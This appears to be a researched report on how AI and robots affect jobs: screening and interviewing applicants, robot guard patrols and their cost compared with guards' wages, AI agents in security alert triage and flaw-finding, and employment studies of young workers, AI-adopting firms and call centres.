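A good cover letter used to take effort, so employers could learn something about an applicant from it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how much a tailored proposal was worth on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job gave a worker the same advantage as bidding $26 less, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who sent more tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job. Once language models were common, both links weakened sharply or vanished.

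Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to ask for more money, and without a way to show their ability they lost jobs to cheaper rivals.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some of its members a tool that writes a tailored cover letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers turned to workers' records on the site instead, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. The study found no change in total hiring or wages.

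In the simulation, employers lose the information in applications and find nothing to replace it, while Cui and colleagues show employers partly replacing it with applicants' track records. Newcomers don't have a track record, so this change could make a first job harder to get. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI and the Job Market* that employers are already hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

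Applicants may soon use AI agents to deal with employers' agents. In a test with constructed CVs, *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) found that an exchange between two such agents changed which candidates got through, not just how many. The test does not show whether the new selection was better.

### Mobley v. Workday and the law

The main legal test of screening software is an American case that began in 2023. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

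In May 2025 the court provisionally let other people join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must face the wider claims, which also concern race and sex. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group in the age claim and to bar the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of other applicants, who could number in the millions. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

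Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer switches the features on and configures them, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all. It adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. This last argument is weak, because people who sue over rejection have nearly all been rejected, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with and without the software. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data in the case do not include applicants' ages.

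Lawmakers have started to put the responsibility on employers. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. These rules were mostly written to address discrimination against groups of people, so a model that strongly favours its own prose could pass an audit that compares results by race and sex.

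### What happens to recruiters

Whether an AI interviewer saves money depends on what recruiters earn. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set the system up. The AI recovers its setup cost after 8,475 interviews at the lowest price, but never at the highest. Where higher wages raise the cost of a human interview to $6.37, it does so after about 3,000 interviews even at the highest price. These are rough figures based on adjusted company costs and a public price list, but they suggest that recruiters in rich countries would face pressure from AI first.

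The saving in labour at PSG was modest. The typical AI interview took 9.6 minutes. If recruiters had spent as long on each of the 40,103 applications assigned to the AI, they would have needed about 6,400 hours over three months, the work of roughly 13 full-time staff. By comparison, 131 recruiters assessed applications during the experiment. They also had to review interviews they had not conducted, which slowed them down. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human.

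Interviews became quicker to arrange, and the human review that followed became the bottleneck. An employer could respond by moving recruiters from interviewing to reviewing, or by automating the review too. An employer that dismissed its interviewers too soon might have to hire again to clear the backlog. The experiment did not measure how many recruiters PSG employed afterwards, so it is evidence that a machine took over a task, but not that jobs disappeared. In a survey, 68% of the recruiters expected AI to have a major effect on them personally, and only 12% expected the effect to be generally positive.

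### Who makes the decision

Hiring software compares applicants with one another, not with a machine that might do the job instead, so it does not by itself make anyone uncompetitive. PSG hired more people when AI did the interviews. Hiring matters to the wider argument because most people depend on wages, and employers are now partly handing the choice of whom to pay to machines, as they are with some other management decisions.

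It is hard to tell from the formal rules how much of the selection has passed from people to machines. At both PSG and micro1, people made the final decision. But PSG's software had already screened out remote applicants whose forms contained too little detail, and recruiters at micro1 mostly relied on a machine's ratings without checking the recording. If Workday wins its argument that recruiters make the decisions, people will be legally responsible for choices they may have made after seeing only the highest-ranked applicants.

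Employers may also have reason to take away managers' remaining discretion. If managers who override a score hire people who leave sooner, a company saves money by forbidding overrides, much as Amazon planned to do with its staffing software. Its rivals would then feel pressure to do the same. So far, the evidence for this advantage comes from jobs that employers fill in large numbers, where a machine has many past cases to learn from.

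## Machines in guarding and cybersecurity

A security guard's work has six parts: watching a site, patrolling it, checking the identity of people who come in, judging whether something is a threat, intervening if it is, and bearing legal responsibility for what happens. Machines now do much of the watching and some of the patrolling, but people still do nearly all of the intervening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers* reports about 1.27 million American jobs in these occupations in 2024, all but 10,300 of them held by guards. Median pay was $38,390 a year, compared with $49,500 for all workers.

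### The parts of a guard's job

Guards who watch cameras may spend most of a shift at a desk in a dark room, following several screens. Few people can keep their full attention on them for eight hours. Software can analyse every camera's video at once and alert someone only when it detects an event such as a person climbing a fence. Ambient.ai sells such a system, and Rothman (2026), in *The Machine That Watches Everything*, suggests that some of the security industry's familiar business models may not survive the change. The Bureau also expects AI cameras to limit the employment of some guards.

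For patrols, Asylon Robotics, an American company, adapts a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics and builds its own drone, which flies from a box on the site. In an interview for Koetsier's *Biggest robot security deal ever?* (2026), Asylon's chief executive, Damon Henry, speaks of running 30 missions a day, seven days a week. A rival robot dog, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, walks along fences looking for holes, suspicious packages and intruders, and sends video to a control room, according to Mewayz's *Robot dogs are protecting data centers Operators are seeing payoffs*, a repost of a Business Insider article.

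Robots on patrol also find hazards unrelated to crime. ASIS International reports that the logistics company GXO has used robots for more than 12,000 patrols or first-response missions. If someone has removed the cover of an access hatch in the yard and left a large hole, for example, the robot reports it and staff on site deal with it.

Identity checks were partly automatic long before AI, because card readers could already check whether a badge was valid. The guard at the gate handles exceptions, such as a visitor whose name is missing from the list or a driver whose papers don't match the load.

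Machines and people now share the work of judging threats. Software flags an event, and a person who may be hundreds of miles away looks at the video and decides what to do. Asylon has analysts in a control centre around the clock to do this. Since most patrols find nothing, one analyst can probably cover several sites, which may account for part of the saving.

A robot dog can film a trespasser and perhaps scare them off, but it can't give first aid or hold a shoplifter until the police arrive. Asylon Robotics itself says on its website that security will always need human guards for medical emergencies and some other situations.

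Legal responsibility is harder to hand over to machines. Most American states license guards, who typically have to be at least 18, pass a background check and complete some training. These rules were written for human guards. If a robot misses an intruder or knocks over a passer-by, the customer, the security company and the manufacturer may dispute who is liable.

### Robots in service

The number of robots is still small. DoNews' *美国机器狗替代保安降本增效，引发就业结构变革* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says Asylon had about 50 robot dogs at 25 customers in August 2026. It puts the saving at $80,000 to $130,000 a year for each post. Automatic summaries can contain errors, but Koetsier reports a similar fleet size in October, "more than 50 robots".

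That month Asylon announced a five-year, $17 million agreement with Securitas, one of the world's largest guarding companies. It covers 26 drones and ground robots for one American critical infrastructure organisation, according to *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026). People on site and in the control centre will work with the machines.

If each of Asylon's 50 robot dogs had replaced a guard post staffed around the clock, together they would have replaced about 210 full-time workers, or one in 6,000 American guards. The true number is probably lower, because some of the robots may patrol places where no guard did before. Henry says the company concentrates on places that people and cameras have never covered well, such as ports that cannot be fenced in and sites with hundreds of miles of fence over rough ground.

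Claims about the robots' effect on crime come from the companies that sell the robots. Koetsier reports a 13% fall in a crime index at some of Asylon's logistics customers, and Boston Dynamics says that some sites went from several thefts or acts of vandalism a month to none. But businesses often buy security after an unusually bad spell of crime, when crime would tend to fall even if they bought nothing. A fair test would compare these sites with similar ones that had no robots.

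### The cost of a guard post

A guard post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time year in American wage statistics is usually 2,080 hours, so the post needs about 4.2 full-time workers. At the median pay of $38,390 a year, they earn about $162,000 together.

The real cost is higher, because the wage figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) leave out overtime, extra pay for night shifts and the cost of benefits. Guards also take holidays and fall ill, so an employer needs more than 4.2 of them to staff one post around the clock. A customer who hires guards through a security company also pays for supervision, insurance and the company's profit. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a page describing an engineering project, puts the price to businesses at $25 to $65 an hour, or $220,000 to $570,000 a year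 for a post.

If the saving of $80,000 to $130,000 is measured against the guards' pay alone, the robot's price would be $32,000 to $82,000 a year. If it is measured against the lowest price billed to customers, $220,000, the robot's price would be $90,000 to $140,000.

The second reading fits Asylon's prices much better. Its service costs about $100,000 to $150,000 a year, according to TechCrunch's *Robot guard dogs help Asylon raise a $26M Series B*. The Securitas agreement works out at about $131,000 a year per system, although it mixes drones with robot dogs and includes some human work. The reported saving is therefore almost certainly measured against a customer's bill for fairly cheap guards. A customer paying $65 an hour would save over $400,000 a year if a robot could take over the whole post.

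At $131,000 a year, a robot costs about $15 per hour of coverage. A security company that charges $25 an hour would have to cut its price to $15 to match it. The median guard earned $18.46 an hour in 2024, about 74% of the $25 price. If wages stay at that share, the guard's wage would have to fall to about $11.

| Yearly price of the robot service | Price per hour of cover | Guard's wage that would match it |
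|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $17.10 | $12.60 |
| $131,000 | $15.00 | $11.00 |
| $100,000 | $11.40 | $8.40 |

These matching wages overstate what the guard could earn, since some of the security company's other costs don't shrink when wages do. If all $6.54 an hour of those other costs stayed fixed, the guard could earn only about $8.40 at the middle price. Even $11 is well below $14.52 an hour, the most that guards in the lowest-paid tenth earned in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*.

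The robot's price thus limits guards' wages, as the packing machine's price limited the packer's, even if the employer never buys a robot. In a Boston Dynamics presentation on perimeter security, a speaker says companies can either keep raising guards' wages or turn to alternatives that provide the same service for less. A manager can make the same comparison when guards ask for a rise.

But the ceiling applies only to work the robot can do, which is why guards still earn far more than $11. Michael Subhan of Ghost Robotics pitches his company's robot as a replacement for one of two guards. The guard who mostly patrols is competing with the robot, while the one who opens the gate for an ambulance may even gain from it. A customer who must keep a guard on site anyway saves nothing by using a robot for work that guard could do between other tasks.

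Some of the industry's cost figures look doubtful. Subhan puts the cost of a human guard at around $150,000, and Small (2026), in *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs for Security*, gives the same figure as an annual cost. That would be $72 an hour for one full-time guard, which is above the top of Carnegie Mellon's range, or $17 an hour for a post staffed around the clock, which is less than the median guard's wage before any overheads.

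The estimates from Boston Dynamics are easier to reconcile with the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's robot costs $175,000 to $300,000 and should pay for itself within two years. That implies savings of at least $87,500 to $150,000 a year, close to the range reported for Asylon. But part of the benefit may come from inspecting equipment or mapping a building site, which guards weren't doing. A company that buys the robot also still needs somebody to monitor and maintain it.

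### Do guards move to harder duties?

The industry responds to worries about jobs by saying that robots will take over dull work and leave guards with something better. In *How a Robot Security Dog Cost Optimizes Your Security Spend*, on Asylon's website, Crowley (2025) writes that guards freed from monotonous tasks will have more meaningful work and be less likely to quit. According to Rocking Robots, the security company Certis makes a similar case for the robots it is deploying with FieldAI, saying they will handle routine tasks while people concentrate on analysis and responding to incidents.

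Many guards quit, and boredom may be one reason. According to Stand for Security (2026), a campaign site summarizing a UC Berkeley Labor Center report, annual turnover among guards reached 89% in 2024, compared with 66% across the private sector. With turnover that high, a company could bring in robots without dismissing anyone, as Amazon plans to do at Stone Mountain, and move the guards who stay to work the robots don't do.

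So far, the number of guards has not fallen. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 675,000 full-time guards and gambling surveillance officers in 2021, about 730,000 in each of the next three years, and 761,000 in 2025. These figures are lower than the Bureau's 1.27 million jobs partly because they leave out part-time workers. The Bureau projects almost no growth between 2024 and 2034, only 5,100 more jobs, but about 162,300 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave the occupation.

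If guards were moving to more skilled duties, we would expect their pay and training to improve. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, their median pay rose from $37,070 in May 2023 to $38,370 a year later, then slipped to $38,020 in 2025. The Bureau's survey pools three years of answers, so a 1% dip means little by itself. The Center for American Progress's *Private Security Officers Struggle With Low Wages, Limited Benefits* finds that guards' wages have been stuck at around $17 an hour for 15 years, since long before robot dogs were on sale, and links the stagnation to businesses contracting out security work.

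Only about half of American states set a minimum number of training hours for unarmed guards, and those minimums range from 4 to 48. Few states require training in calming a confrontation or handling a crisis, the skills guards would need if robots took over routine patrols.

Harder duties may also be more dangerous. Guards already die at work at more than twice the rate of the average worker, and assaults and other violence account for nearly two-thirds of their fatal injuries. Walking past locked doors is usually safe, so if a robot does the walking and calls the guard only when it finds someone, confrontations make up more of the guard's shift. But the guard can check the video first and call the police instead of going. Henry says that robot patrols have helped protect the human guards at Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta.

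These national figures cannot show whether robots improve guards' work, because a few dozen robots could not noticeably change the pay or training of more than a million people. Records from the sites that have robots would be far more useful, especially if they covered guards' hours, wages and injuries before and after the robots arrived. Until companies publish such records, the promise of better work is mainly a sales argument with little data to support it.

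### Alerts, software flaws and repairs

Companies also employ people to guard their computers, and much of this work divides in a similar way. Security analysts watch a stream of alerts, such as a login from an unusual country or a laptop contacting an unfamiliar server. Most alerts are harmless, but somebody has to find out which ones aren't. AI agents can now do the first round of sorting. An agent collects records of what the account did before and after the alert, looks for an innocent explanation such as a business trip, and either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst with a summary.

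Software has an advantage over a robot dog because it can intervene, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a computer within seconds. Employers may still want a person to approve the more drastic steps, since a false alarm could cut a hospital off from its patients' records.

Agents also try to find software flaws before attackers can use them. An agent reads a program's code, guesses what input the program might mishandle, then writes that input and runs the program on it. A crash is good evidence that the guess was right. Each test takes little time, so the agent can make hundreds of wrong guesses and keep trying. Agents have found more flaws as they have improved.

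Repairs take longer and still require people. A program's maintainers have to confirm that a flaw is real, change the code without breaking other software that relies on it, and publish a new version. Every user then has to install it, which may mean interrupting a system that customers depend on. AI can write patches too, but that doesn't remove the need to review them or choose a safe time to install them.

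Suppose a team can repair 20 flaws a week, and AI raises the number of reported flaws from 15 a week to 60. The team used to keep up, but now its backlog grows by 40 a week. Automating the search has made the people who repair flaws more valuable, much as the AI interviewer at PSG left human recruiters with a queue of interviews to review. Both groups keep this advantage only as long as machines can't also do the repairs and reviews.

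The official outlook for information security analysts is much better than for guards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 analysts in 2024, with median pay of about $125,000, and projected that their number would grow by 29% over ten years. But their higher pay also gives employers a stronger reason to automate their work. Staffing one analyst's desk around the clock costs about $525,000 a year in pay alone, more than three times as much as staffing a guard post.

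The 2025 projection doesn't separate beginners from experienced staff, so it could prove right overall even if junior hiring falls. Sorting alerts is a common first job in cybersecurity. If agents take it over, employers may hire fewer beginners even while they are short of people who can repair systems, a skill those beginners would have learned.

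## What employment records show so far

A job that disappears at one company may reappear at another, so counting robots in warehouses or at guard posts is a poor way to judge their effect on total employment. Economists look for that effect in payrolls, job advertisements and official surveys. They did this for industrial robots, such as welding arms in car factories, long before they did it for AI.

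### Industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Areas that depended on car making were more exposed to robots, because carmakers installed many and hospitals almost none. A struggling car town might have lost jobs even without robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, which local troubles in America could hardly have caused.

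"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42%. The estimate relies partly on a model, because comparing areas shows how much worse those with more exposure to robots did, but not how much people everywhere gained from cheaper goods such as cars.

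Later studies found more mixed effects. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues reported in 2021 that robots had reduced factory employment in Germany, but that new service jobs fully offset the losses. Workers who already had factory jobs mostly kept them, often with new tasks, and the losses fell on young people who would otherwise have started in manufacturing. In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that manufacturers that bought robots took on more staff, but their competitors shrank and overall employment tended to fall.

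Employment data can mislead when they cover only some of the affected firms or workers. Data on only the French firms with robots would suggest that robots create jobs, and data on only experienced German workers would suggest that robots are harmless. Both mistakes are easy to repeat with AI. The French result is also some of the clearest evidence that, at least in manufacturing, firms that hold back from automation can lose business to firms that automate.

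### Young workers in exposed occupations

Many studies start from AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. In one widely used version, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Software developers and customer service workers score high, and nursing aides score low.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, combined AI exposure scores with records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The figure controls for changes that affected everyone at a firm, so company-wide job cuts would not be attributed to AI.

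The revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) uses a simpler measure and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, through June 2026. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown 10% (89 workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 110).

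The rise from 16% to 19% therefore reflects both a change in the labour market and a change of method. On the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in less than a year. The earlier kind of estimate, which accounts for firm-wide changes, still points in the same direction, but it has become more sensitive to choices of method since the economists improved their data.

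Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment at the companies in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

The largest weakness is that exposed jobs are more often graduate jobs, and young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. The table shows employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, before and after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

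| Age | Unadjusted | Allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap for the youngest workers and leaves it on the edge of statistical significance. But this may overcorrect, because if AI is especially good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a poor market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

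The sample has few very small firms, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do. But other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on total unemployment was slight. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes similar results on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

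### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone uses it there. Danish statisticians ask firms each year whether they use AI, so Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) could identify the firms that do in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank. They linked the firms' answers to a register of every wage payment in the country.

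One study measured how far employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 departed from its 2021–2022 growth trend, and compared the result with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Before 2023, the two groups had followed their trends almost equally closely. After two years, employment at the AI adopters had fallen 6% further behind its trend than employment at the other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%.

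The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff (counting two half-time workers as one), where employment fell about 15% below its earlier path. Employment at larger adopters stayed on its earlier path, although it shifted towards occupations that are less exposed to AI. The adopters as a group shrank by hiring less, not by dismissing people. Their employment in exposed occupations ended up about 25% below its earlier path, compared with 7% in other occupations.

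Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. Managers may adopt AI as part of a plan to shrink the workforce, in which case the firm might have shrunk without it. The method also projects growth from 2021 and 2022 onto the next three years, and those two years were unusual because economies were recovering from the pandemic. Comparing adopters with other firms removes this problem only if both groups would have slowed equally without AI.

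About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them, so some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, not because it was already doing it.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) reached a more positive result in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* They analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and counted a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI. They then studied adopters' foreign subsidiaries. A parent company that adopts AI in Germany, for example, probably isn't responding to the labour market in Portugal, where its subsidiary operates. Studying subsidiaries therefore comes closer to an experiment than comparing firms that chose AI for themselves.

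Juniors became a smaller share of the workforce at these subsidiaries than at similar ones whose parents had not adopted AI. This was mostly because senior employment grew, not because junior employment fell, and total employment may have risen slightly. The junior share also fell in the American result, but this result is much better for young people looking for work.

The study's weak point is that it measures adoption by job advertisements. Any company that advertises for people to work with AI is already recruiting, and a company that only gives its existing staff a chatbot counts as a non-adopter. The study also covers only multinational companies, which are often large, and the large adopters in Denmark didn't shrink either.

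### AI agents and job advertisements

Most of these records come from a period when people used AI mainly by asking a chatbot questions. AI agents can take over longer pieces of work, so they might affect hiring more. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Agents accounted for 8.5% of the text its models processed in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

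Few companies publish how much they use agents, so the four economists inferred each company's exposure from its share price. They measured the weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, then checked over 26 weeks whether a company's shares tended to do better or worse than expected from the market's overall movement when agent use grew quickly. Companies whose shares did better got a high exposure score. The economists matched these scores to 34.8 million American job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries.

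The main test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, on September 29, 2025. Before the release, exposure was not significantly related to growth in job advertisements. In the six months after it, a company one standard deviation more exposed than another had 4.73% lower growth in advertisements. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about one company in six is at least one standard deviation above the average.) The reduction was 4.54% for jobs below senior level, and there was no significant reduction for senior jobs.

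The timing is suggestive, but share prices are an indirect measure. They move for many reasons, and 26 weeks is a short time in which to isolate one. Borri and colleagues checked the scores against companies' official reports. A company one standard deviation more exposed was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the following six months, compared with an average chance of 5.5%. So the scores reflect something about agents, though not very precisely.

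Two other results complicate the interpretation. In the wider data, which don't depend on the Claude Code release, the link with job advertisements was strongest among health companies, whose share prices on average moved in the opposite direction to agent use. The usual exposure scores for occupations also barely predicted changes in a firm's job advertisements, although the American payroll study relies on such scores.

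Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. A company can advertise less because fewer people are leaving, and AI makes advertisements so easy to write that some employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling. The 4.73% is a difference between companies, so total advertising could have been rising or falling at the time.

### Why beginners might lose work first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from a textbook. A new accountant or programmer has mostly this kind of knowledge. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice, such as which client's figures need a second look. In the payroll data, employment of young workers fell in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew in those that depend on tacit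 knowledge.

AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the model. Autor and colleagues found a similar split between automation and augmentation in the patents they studied. Anthropic's classification is based on one company's product and was made using Claude itself, so it is only a rough guide to how people use AI at work.

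A more ordinary explanation is that beginners suffer whenever employers cut hiring, whatever the reason. A hiring freeze lets experienced workers keep their jobs but makes it harder for new graduates to find one. Since 2022, American employers have hired fewer people and fewer workers have left, in exposed occupations and elsewhere. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, and the employment gap between the two groups opened because hiring fell further in the most exposed jobs.

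As in cybersecurity, employers may regret this later. The former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior staff would come from if junior jobs disappeared, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Each firm has an incentive to leave the training to others, since a trained worker can move to a competitor. If AI learns the tacit part of the job before today's seniors retire, a shortage of senior staff will matter less to employers, but that won't help the people they would have trained.

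### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses because chatbots were built partly to answer customers' questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall.

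The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT's release, but then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office jobs is therefore an unlikely cause. Other changes specific to call centres could still explain the pattern, such as apps that let customers change bookings themselves, and Revelio did not compare call centres that use AI with ones that don't.

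Revelio also followed people who left, and found that only 10.8% of those who moved to other work in middle-income countries went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These workers were still competitive enough to find work, but many had lost one of the better routes into office work.

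The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that overseas call centres are still hiring. The Philippine figure includes information technology and back-office work, so it could grow even if fewer people were answering phones. Call-centre work could also be moving to cheaper countries while the world total falls. A chatbot has to be very cheap to undercut PSG's recruits, who earn a few hundred dollars a month.

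### Studies that found no effect

In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. EconoTimes adds that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

Humlum and Vestergaard had reached a similar result for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, they could rule out average effects of more than about 2% on either.

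In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study recent graduates, the group that should be most at risk. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

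These results conflict less with the others than they seem to, because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the American payroll sample, and at the start just over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall in that half is about 1% of all the jobs in the sample. National employment often moves by that much for other reasons, so a study of the whole workforce could easily miss it.

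The Danish job losses are small because the adopters that shrank were small firms, which together employed too few people to affect the national total. AI-exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms that had adopted AI. The rest occurred because those industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

Reduced hiring is also harder to see than dismissals. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 leave each year and it normally replaces them all. If it replaces only 14, it ends the year with 94 employees, but layoff statistics don't record the decline because it dismissed nobody. The six people it didn't hire may find work elsewhere, perhaps in jobs they like less. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, the payroll data show one fewer young programmer, but Fairlie and Wu's data still count that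 graduate as employed.

The two Danish studies probably disagree partly because people who already have jobs can keep their pay and hours while their employer stops recruiting. Humlum and Vestergaard also stopped measuring earlier, and the gap that Bonin and colleagues measured nearly doubled after its second year. But some of the disagreement may be real. Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at whole workplaces and found no clear effect, and the two studies define the use of AI differently.

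None of the studies that looked at pay found it falling. Base pay has not diverged in the American payroll data, wages did not respond at the Danish adopters, and Borri and colleagues found no decline in advertised wages. So far, these records do not support the argument that wages will follow the cost of machines, though employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so hiring would probably react first.

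### Other possible causes

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to measure because companies already had other reasons to hire fewer young programmers when it was released. American interest rates had been rising since March 2022, and higher rates discourage companies from expanding, especially those that depend on investors' money. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

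Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other possible explanations. These vary between occupations, so any of them could happen to correlate with AI exposure. Brookings also warns that results can depend on which measure of AI a researcher picks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap for the youngest workers, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15.2. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. But adjusting for interest rates, remote work and education together reduced it to 8 points, which is within the margin of error.

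Over-hiring is harder to rule out, because young workers in exposed occupations were already on a different path from others during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their revision, that these workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022 and later fell below it. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Over-hiring might account for the first year or so of the decline, but it poorly explains why the gap was still growing in mid-2026.

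Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Companies that learned to manage people remotely during the pandemic may have realised that their staff could live in other countries. If so, some of the jobs that seem to have gone to AI have gone to people abroad.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations. Several kinds of records support this, and other explanations don't fit the timing of the drop or the ages of the workers affected very well. The size of the effect is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive, not causal.

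### Machines that could do every job

Even a perfect study of this kind could not test what would happen if machines did nearly everything better than people, because the method needs a comparison group. Comparing programmers with nurses would show an effect if AI reduced demand for programmers by 20% and left demand for nurses unchanged, but not if it reduced demand for both by 20%. Bonin and colleagues already have a mild form of this problem. Because 43% of the firms in the Danish survey used AI by 2025, the researchers no longer considered the remaining firms a credible comparison and studied the adopters of 2023 instead.

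The losses are small today partly because people can find other work. A call-centre worker can move into sales, and a graduate whom a software company turns down can train as a nurse. The argument about uncompetitive workers concerns a time when machines can do those jobs too, and records from an economy with plenty of other work for people can't show what wages would be then.

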